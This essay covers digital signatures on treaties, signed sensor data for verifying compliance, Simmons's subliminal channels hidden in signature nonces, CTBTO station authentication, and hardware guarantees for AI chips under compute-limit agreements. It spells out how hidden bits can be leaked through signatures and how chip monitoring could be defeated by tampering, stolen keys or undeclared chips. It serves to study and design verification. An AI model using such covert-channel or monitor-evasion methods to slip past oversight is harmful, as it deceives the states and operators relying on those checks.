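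Bakyov suggests that states have tried digital signatures on memoranda because little is at stake if somebody later challenges the method. For the same reason, these cases are limited evidence that states would accept digital signatures on a binding treaty.

The agreement of July 2020 sets the terms on which the World Bank uses EU funds for development projects. According to the European Commission's *The Commission uses its own e-Signature service to sign an international agreement* (2020), it was the first international agreement the Commission signed with its own service, EU Sign.

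### What "signed digitally" meant in June 2026

The US–Iran memorandum, which was meant to end a war, is by far the most important of the four agreements, and the facts about its signing are the hardest to establish. Reuters reporters Holland and Martinez (2026), in *Iran MOU was signed on Wednesday by Trump and Iran president*, cite a US official who said that Vice President JD Vance and Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Baqer Qalibaf, signed digitally on Sunday 14 June with President Trump as a witness, and that Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on Wednesday 17 June.

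Other accounts don't quite match:

- Caixin Global's *Trump says China helped resolve US-Iran conflict by staying neutral* (2026) reports that a US official had earlier counted Trump among those who signed electronically.
- Iran's Foreign Ministry's *Digital Signing of the Iran–United States Memorandum of Understanding* states that both presidents signed digitally on the 17th, Pezeshkian in Tehran and Trump at the Palace of Versailles.
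- Iran International (2026), citing CNN, reports that Trump signed a hard copy at Versailles.
- Popov, in *Иран и США официально подписали меморандум о взаимопонимании*, quotes the Axios journalist Barak Ravid, who wrote that Iran and the mediators received a photograph of the copy Trump signed.

Neither government appears to have published the technical method. "Digitally" could mean a cryptographic signature, a signature drawn with a finger on a tablet or a photograph of an ink signature. The photograph is the best-supported explanation for Trump's signature at Versailles, but the method used on the Sunday is unknown. A photograph alone, like a typed name, offers no mathematical protection.

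The uncertainty about the date could have affected when the United States had to begin lifting its naval blockade. The text published by Axios' *READ* (2026) requires it to begin "immediately upon the signing", so if the Sunday signatures counted, that duty began three days earlier.

Outsiders can't be sure of the text either. Axios transcribed an official's reading of it to reporters and warned that the transcript might be inexact. The copy in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) has blanks for the date and place. Iran published its own version, and Siasat's *Iran publishes own version of US deal, exposing key changes* reports that its wording differs on Lebanon, shipping and the nuclear programme.

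Some of the differences may be harmless. By an old custom, each state's copy of a two-party agreement names that state first. Translation could explain other differences. Iran International's *Persian text of Iran-US memorandum also signed by both sides* (2026), citing an Iranian news agency, reports that the parties also signed a Persian version. If the two governments had published digitally signed files, anyone could have checked whether both had approved the same files.

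Lawyers also disagree about whether the memorandum is binding. The International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* notes that words such as "undertake" suggest a legal commitment, but that the text lacks the usual clauses on disputes, amendment and termination. It also quotes the treaty scholar Duncan Hollis, who calls the memorandum's legal status "decidedly murky". A sentence stating whether the memorandum was binding could have settled this, as one did for Estonia and Finland.

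### A procedure for two states

Suppose two invented states, Norland and Veria, want to sign a ceasefire that binds them immediately. Norland works in French and Veria in Persian. They could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the bytes.** The negotiators produce one final file in each language, in an archival format that includes its fonts and can't run scripts. Two files can look identical and still have different hashes. For example, the Persian and Arabic forms of the letter yeh look the same in the middle of a word but have different computer codes. Freezing the files prevents a dispute about which draft was final.
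2. **Write the manifest.** It covers every file, including maps and annexes, so neither side can pair the agreed text with an older map.
3. **Exchange keys.** Norland's foreign minister signs full powers on paper that name the signatory and include the hash of that person's public key. Norland's ambassador delivers them to Veria's foreign ministry. Veria's ambassador in Norland then asks the ministry there to confirm the hash, so an impostor would have to deceive people in both capitals. Veria does the same in return. This prevents disputes about whose key it was and whether its owner had authority to sign.
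4. **Sign.** Each official compares the hashes on a second computer and then signs the manifest. Neither state can now produce a different text and claim that the other side signed it.
5. **Timestamp.** Each state chooses a timestamp service, and both services timestamp both signatures. This prevents an argument about when the ceasefire began. It also stops a state from blaming a signature on a thief who stole the key at a later date.
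6. **Deposit.** Both states and a depositary keep the files, manifest, signatures, full powers and timestamps, and the states publish the manifest's hash. Neither can then quietly replace the text. The depositary renews the timestamps as algorithms age.

The manifest might contain:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Ceasefire agreement, French | Hash 3fa0… |
| Ceasefire agreement, Persian | Hash b81c… |
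| Map of the ceasefire line | Hash 07d2… |
| If the two languages differ | Both texts are equally authentic |
| Effect of signature | Binding once the depositary has both signatures |

The last two entries should also appear in the agreement itself, because lawyers will look for them there. The hashes can't show that the French and Persian texts mean the same thing, so each state still needs its own translators.

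The final entry deals with the advantage of signing second, which hardly exists when two people sign at the same table. If Norland signs first and sends its signature to Veria, Veria can wait to see how the fighting goes before deciding whether to sign. Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi showed in 1980 that no fixed sequence of messages between two parties can remove this advantage without help from a third party. Here, the depositary is the third party, and it collects both signatures before releasing either.

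States at war often have no embassies in each other's capitals. A mediator could carry the keys instead, as long as both sides trust it not to swap them. Using two mediators would be safer, because each state could compare the keys they delivered.

Veria could still claim that a thief had its key on the day of signing. Witnesses are the best evidence against that claim, and the states could provide them by holding a video call in which each official reads the manifest's hash aloud.

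### Whose root of trust would states accept?

Norland and Veria exchange keys directly, so they don't need a certificate authority. Direct exchange becomes impractical for a treaty open to all 193 UN members, which form 193 × 192 / 2 = 18,528 pairs. If every state gives its key to one depositary instead, 193 exchanges are enough.

States are unlikely to accept a root that a rival controls. The rival could issue a false certificate for another state's foreign minister or revoke a real one. Sanctions have already led certificate authorities to revoke certificates in Iran and Russia. A private company's root, such as the one behind the 1998 ceremony, has the same problem because the company has to obey its government.

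Electronic passports are a better model. Each country signs the data on its passports' chips under its own root. Countries share these roots directly or through a directory run by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. Border computers accept each root only for that country's passports, so a careless or hostile country can't issue passports in another's name.

Foreign ministries could do the same. Each would certify only its own officials, and the UN would distribute the list of roots. The UN's list would be a tempting target for attackers. A transparency log with witnesses run by rival states would help each ministry spot a false entry under its own name.

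### Rules written for other purposes

EU law already requires member states to recognise each other's "qualified" electronic signatures, which have the same legal effect as handwritten ones. A qualified signature requires a certificate from a supervised provider and a private key in an approved device, which the provider may operate remotely. Two EU governments could use such signatures for an agreement between themselves, but a country outside the EU has no general duty to recognise them.

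UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, has drafted rules for a wider group of countries. Its convention on electronic communications, in force since 2013, provides that a contract isn't invalid merely because it is electronic. The convention favours no particular technology and sets out when an electronic method counts as equivalent to a handwritten signature. LegaCarta's *UNCITRAL Model Law on Electronic Signatures* describes an earlier text, from 2001, that countries can copy into national law. The model law presumes that an electronic signature is equivalent to a handwritten one if it meets certain tests of technical reliability.

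These texts don't by themselves govern treaties. The convention applies to business contracts between parties with places of business in different countries, so it doesn't cover agreements such as ceasefires, though negotiators can still borrow its ideas. The Vienna Convention covers agreements "in written form" but doesn't require ink, so states can agree to sign electronically and should record that choice in the text.

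### What the UN Treaty Section accepts

The Treaty Section, which handles the Secretary-General's work as depositary, has done more to accept electronic copies than electronic signatures. Its older guidance allows states to email a scan of signed full powers. The letter of April 2026 asks governments to make appointments to sign treaties in New York and requires signed documents, but it doesn't mention electronic signatures. A government that wants to use one should therefore get the section's agreement first.

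The rules may change. In 2023, the UN General Assembly called for an update to the Secretary-General's handbook of depositary practice and scheduled a debate on technology in treaty-making (*Strengthening and promoting the international treaty framework*, 2023). In that debate, in October 2025, Singapore's representative argued that electronic signatures reduce the need for long and costly journeys (Khng, *Statement by Mr Nathaniel Khng*, 2025). Speaking for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, Aitken praised the digital transmission of full powers and ratifications (*Plenary debate on Strengthening and Promoting the International Treaty Framework*, 2025). Much of that can be done with scans of ink signatures.

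Other depositaries set their own rules. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Electronic depositary procedures* lets states deposit ratifications electronically if they include a certified copy and a statement that it matches the original.

### Paper, ceremony and distance

The best arguments for digital signing are that leaders can sign sooner and don't have to travel. The US and Iranian presidents had planned a ceremony in Switzerland for Friday 19 June, and signing remotely brought the agreement forward by two days, which can save many lives in a war. Estonia's prime minister argued in 2013 that digital signatures save his country time worth 2% of its annual output, but that figure covers everyday paperwork and has little to do with treaties.

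Digital signatures also make some forgeries easier to detect. Before the Iraq war of 2003, forged papers appeared to show that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq. One letter carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade before the date on the letter. If Niger had always signed its agreements digitally, the lack of a valid signature would have raised suspicion at once. It would not have proved forgery, though, because governments making a secret deal might avoid leaving a signature that anyone can check.

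A public ceremony has political value that a digitally signed file lacks. According to Popov, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman argued that breaking an agreement has more serious consequences when both presidents have signed it. Cameras and witnesses also make it hard for a leader to deny having signed. But a ceremony doesn't guarantee compliance. The NUS Middle East Institute's *Why the US-Iran MOU Can Be a Game-Changer* reports that Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz soon after the signing and that both sides launched new attacks.

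Paper is also durable. People can read a well-kept parchment after centuries without special software, while a digital archive needs regular maintenance. Every state can use paper, even those with few computer specialists, and a new attack on elliptic-curve cryptography doesn't affect it.

States can use both paper and digital signatures. Their leaders can sign paper in front of witnesses and cameras, and officials can then digitally sign a manifest with the hashes of the text and of a scan of the signed pages, so that anyone can check a copy. The agreement should also specify whether the paper or the file prevails if the two differ.

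## Signed monitoring data for checking compliance with agreements

After two states sign an agreement, each still has to find out whether the other is keeping it. Suppose Norland and Veria, the invented states from the previous section, ban nuclear tests, and Norland buries a seismometer in Veria to detect underground explosions. The readings reach Norland over Veria's cables. Norland worries that Veria will replace the recording of an explosion with one from a quiet day, while Veria worries that the device also transmits secrets, such as the movements of nearby troops.

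Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In his terms, Veria is the "host" and Norland is the "monitor".

### Why a shared secret fails

Norland and the sensor could share a secret key and use it to encrypt the readings, but Veria would then have to pass on messages it can't read. If Norland gives Veria the key, Veria can check the messages but can also forge them. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a compromise in which the host, here Veria, gets each key just after the message has been sent. The host can then no longer forge that message, but it also can't stop any hidden message sent inside it.

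With digital signatures, the sensor signs each message with a private key kept inside a tamper-resistant module, and Veria gets the public key in advance. Veria can then read every message and check its signature before it leaves the country, but can't forge one. Simmons worked on such schemes in several papers, including *Verification of Treaty Compliance – Revisited* (1983). Omura's *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* suggests also sending the same signed data to the United Nations.

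A UN official might not trust Norland either. Norland built the sensor and may have kept a copy of the private key, so it could forge a recording of an explosion that never happened. It could also leak the key on purpose, and then nobody could rely on recordings that clear Veria.

Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) solves this by chaining two or more authentication systems, one from each party. For example, Norland and Veria could each install a signing unit beside the sensor and accept a recording only if it had both signatures. Each state would need to trust only the unit it supplied, and forging a recording would require all the parties to collude. Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but the paper assumes that the sensor works and deals only with manipulation of the data.

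Later designs also let the host see the data before the monitor does. *Novel Authentication* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes a "Red Box" for monitoring nuclear warheads. The box checks that data came from genuine monitoring equipment, signs the data and gives them to the host, who reviews them and then forwards them to the monitor.

### Hidden messages in valid signatures

In 1978 the United States considered letting the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the Soviet Union needed signatures that it could verify and the United States could not forge. *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (ScienceBlogs, 2018) describes a sealed unit in each silo that had a Soviet-built cryptographic module and would report "missile" or "no missile".

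Simmons realised that the module could hide extra information in its replies. Ten hidden bits would be enough to identify a silo, because 2^10 is 1,024. ScienceBlogs reports that the NSA thought the trick would be easy to prevent in practice, and that the United States dropped the plan because of its cost. (The account rests on what Simmons remembered some 20 years later, and one reader doubted that the missiles were Minutemen.)

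Simmons named this kind of hidden route a subliminal channel. In his simplest example, a message consists of 48 bits of data and 16 zeros, and the sender encrypts all 64 bits with a secret key. Anyone can decrypt the result with a public key and check for the zeros. A random forgery passes one time in 65,536. If the sender secretly has two encryption keys, and the public key correctly decrypts the output of either, the sender can use the first key to send a hidden 0 and the second to send a hidden 1. The host sees the expected message in both cases. The hidden bit doubles the number of acceptable encrypted messages, so a random forgery now passes one time in 32,768.

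ECDSA signatures can carry hidden bits without this drawback, because the signer already picks a random nonce each time. In the earlier example, the private key was 7 and the hash of the file was 15. The nonce 5 gives the valid signature (9, 8), and the nonce 3 gives another, (10, 3). Norland's engineers could program the sensor to choose nonces that make the first number odd when troops are nearby and even when there are none. On a real curve, the sensor would find a suitable nonce after two tries on average. If it also scrambles the bit with a secret that only Norland knows, the pattern of odd and even numbers looks random to Veria.

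Norland can receive much more if it knows the private key, because it can then recover the whole nonce:

k = (z + r·d) / s = (15 + 9 × 7) / 8 = 5 mod 19

The sensor can therefore hide about 32 bytes in each signature on a 256-bit curve by using an encrypted message as the nonce. Simmons demonstrated this technique in 1985 with ElGamal signatures, a forerunner of ECDSA.

### Taking away the sensor's choice

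Veria can insist on a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, such as RSA with a fixed format. Ed25519's fixed rule for nonces isn't enough, because Veria can't check that the sensor followed it without knowing the sensor's secret prefix.

Alternatively, Veria can help choose the nonce. With the same small curve:

1. The sensor picks the secret number 2 and sends Veria the point 2·G = (6, 3).
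2. Veria picks 3 and sends it to the sensor.
3. The sensor signs with the nonce 2 + 3 = 5, which gives (9, 8).
4. Veria adds 3·G = (10, 6) to (6, 3), gets (9, 16), and checks that the signature starts with 9.

The sensor had to commit to its number before receiving Veria's, so it can't steer the result. Veria never learns the sensor's number, so it can't work out the nonce or the private key. The signature (9, 11) is also valid, so the sensor could encode one bit by choosing between 8 and 11 for the second half. To prevent this, the states need a rule that Veria accepts only the smaller number.

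A rigged sensor could still fake a failure to reject certain joint nonces, so Veria should count the failures. It could also hide bits in the last digits of its readings, where nobody can tell them from noise. To rule that out, Veria would have to inspect the sensor's design before Norland installs it.

### How the nuclear test-ban network signs its data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, but its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a monitoring network. Stations record vibrations in the ground, sea and air, and collect radioactive particles and gases. At the end of 2025, 293 of the 321 planned stations were certified, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

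In the 1990s, Sandia's engineers helped plan the network's security. Draelos, in *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, called for public-key signatures both on the stations' data and on commands sent to the stations. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) sets out how this works:

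1. A hardware token at the station creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. The station's operator sends the public key to a certificate authority through a secure portal. The resulting certificate goes into a shared directory.
3. The station divides its readings into blocks called frames and attaches an ECDSA signature to each.
4. The data centre in Vienna and the member states' own centres check the signatures. Vienna does not use data with a failed signature to detect explosions.
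5. The station checks signatures on incoming commands, for example to recalibrate an instrument or change a key.

An operator can replace a key without losing data by briefly keeping both the old key and the new one. Guralp Systems' *CD1.1 User Manual*, for a device that digitises seismic readings, describes a command that creates the new key pair in an inactive slot. The station usually switches to the new pair only after the data centre has installed the new certificate. Reinitialising the card that holds the keys destroys all of them and interrupts the flow of data. The manual lists the card's default PIN as 1234, which operators should change.

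The CTBTO has already had to replace its signature algorithm once. Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues report in *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software* that it adopted DSA, an older American standard, in 1999, with keys of up to 1,024 bits and the hash function SHA-1. Both became too weak. Stations in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine tested its replacement, ECDSA, in 2018. The maker of the stations' usual tokens, which cost more than €1,000 each, had meanwhile stopped producing them, so the CTBTO added support for a €56 smart card. Miljanovic and colleagues acknowledge that handling keys and certificates often caused problems when setting up stations. The CTBTO will eventually have to replace ECDSA too, because a large quantum computer could break it on any curve.

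In Simmons's design, the host could not sign anything alone. By contrast, the CTBTO's April 2026 course, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, teaches people nominated by member states to create keys and install certificates. A good token stops them from copying the private key, but somebody with access to the equipment could give the token false readings to sign.

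A signature can't reveal that somebody has muffled or moved a seismometer. The stations therefore keep their equipment in locked vaults with switches that report any opening. Analysts also compare each station with the rest of the network, since a large earthquake that appears on every seismometer except one suggests a problem with that one.

A state could also cut a station off. The CTBTO's communications network was available 96.6% of the time in 2025, short of its 99.5% target, mostly because of power cuts and maintenance at some sites. An outage is therefore not suspicious in itself. The monitoring network's best protection is redundancy, because stations in many other countries can detect the same explosion.

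### Signed reports from AI chips

An agreement on AI might limit how much computing power anyone can use to train a single model. Each state's chips would be in its own data centres, so other states would have Norland's problem of trusting reports from someone else's territory. The chips' owners would also want to protect their models and data, as Veria wants to protect its military secrets.

In three papers in 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would get a second processor that monitors whether the chip's use follows agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. In the design they examine most closely, the second processor has direct access to the data entering and leaving the chip, so it doesn't have to rely on the owner's software. A signed report could then show that in March a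 chip took part in no training run above an agreed limit, without describing the model.

The papers consider two kinds of agreement. In one, the hardware supplies evidence and the states decide what to do about violations. In the other, the chips enforce the rules themselves, and states change the rules through signed updates. Each chip would contain the public keys of several states and accept an update only if enough of them had signed it, either separately or together with a single threshold signature.

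Parts of this already exist. NVIDIA's data-centre chips have had their own signing keys since the H100, announced in 2022. They run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and they can sign reports about their firmware and settings, but not about how much training they have done. The guarantee processor, its enclosure, and firmware that needs several states' signatures were still designs in the 2025 papers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, also warned that many of the technologies for checking such agreements had yet to be built or tested under attack.

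Signed chip reports would also need protection against hidden messages. If a chip signed one report an hour and hid 32 bytes in each, it could leak about 280 kilobytes a year, which is plenty for passwords and encryption keys. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips could leak 28 GB a year, a fifth of the 140 GB model from an earlier section. Petrie and colleagues want the whole system to be open source so that every side can inspect it, but each state would still have to confirm that its chips match the published design. RSA or jointly chosen nonces would make inspection easier.

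### Four ways the AI proposals could fail

A state could open the enclosure and change the data the guarantee processor receives. The proposed defence is an enclosure that detects intrusion and responds, for example by erasing the keys or disabling the chip. Protecting a chip is harder than protecting a seismometer, because the owner has thousands of identical chips to practise on and may lose little if some of them stop working.

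A leaked key would let a state sign false reports without touching the chip again. TEE.fail, the attack on Intel servers described earlier, extracted signing keys cheaply, and a government could spend far more. If every chip has its own key, one leak affects only one chip, but someone who stole the manufacturer's certification key could create credentials for any number of fake chips that report compliance. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of checking, including separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, so a forged report would have to agree with other evidence. Simmons's chained signatures would also help, since a forger would need keys from modules built by rival states.

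Chips that a state never declares are a more serious problem, because they send no reports. Unlike a secret nuclear test, which seismometers in other countries pick up, a secret training run leaves no trace on declared chips elsewhere. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that states track AI chips through the supply chain, so that nobody could collect a large number unnoticed. The flexHEG papers consider fitting the hardware to all chips that matter for AI, and Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes. These proposals do not cover the chips that companies sold before any such agreement, which inspectors would have to find and register.

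Jointly signed updates create a different risk, that one state refuses to sign. With five states, the choice of threshold has these effects:

| Signatures needed | Who can block an update | Who can impose one on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Any one state | Nobody |
| 4 of 5 | Any two states | Any four |
| 3 of 5 | Any three states | Any three |

The third flexHEG paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, uses game theory to argue that a comprehensive agreement could remain stable under reasonable assumptions about what states want and how much they fear a catastrophe. But even if no state abandons the agreement, one could withhold its signature from an update to win concessions on something else. The agreement also has to specify what happens while a signature is being withheld. If the old rules stay in force, a known security flaw may remain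 unpatched on every chip. If the chips stop working when the rules expire, any state that can block an update can threaten all the others' data centres.

States could require three signatures for security fixes and five for changes to the rules. But a fix to the guarantee processor can also change how it applies the rules, so each state would need to read the new code and rebuild it before signing.
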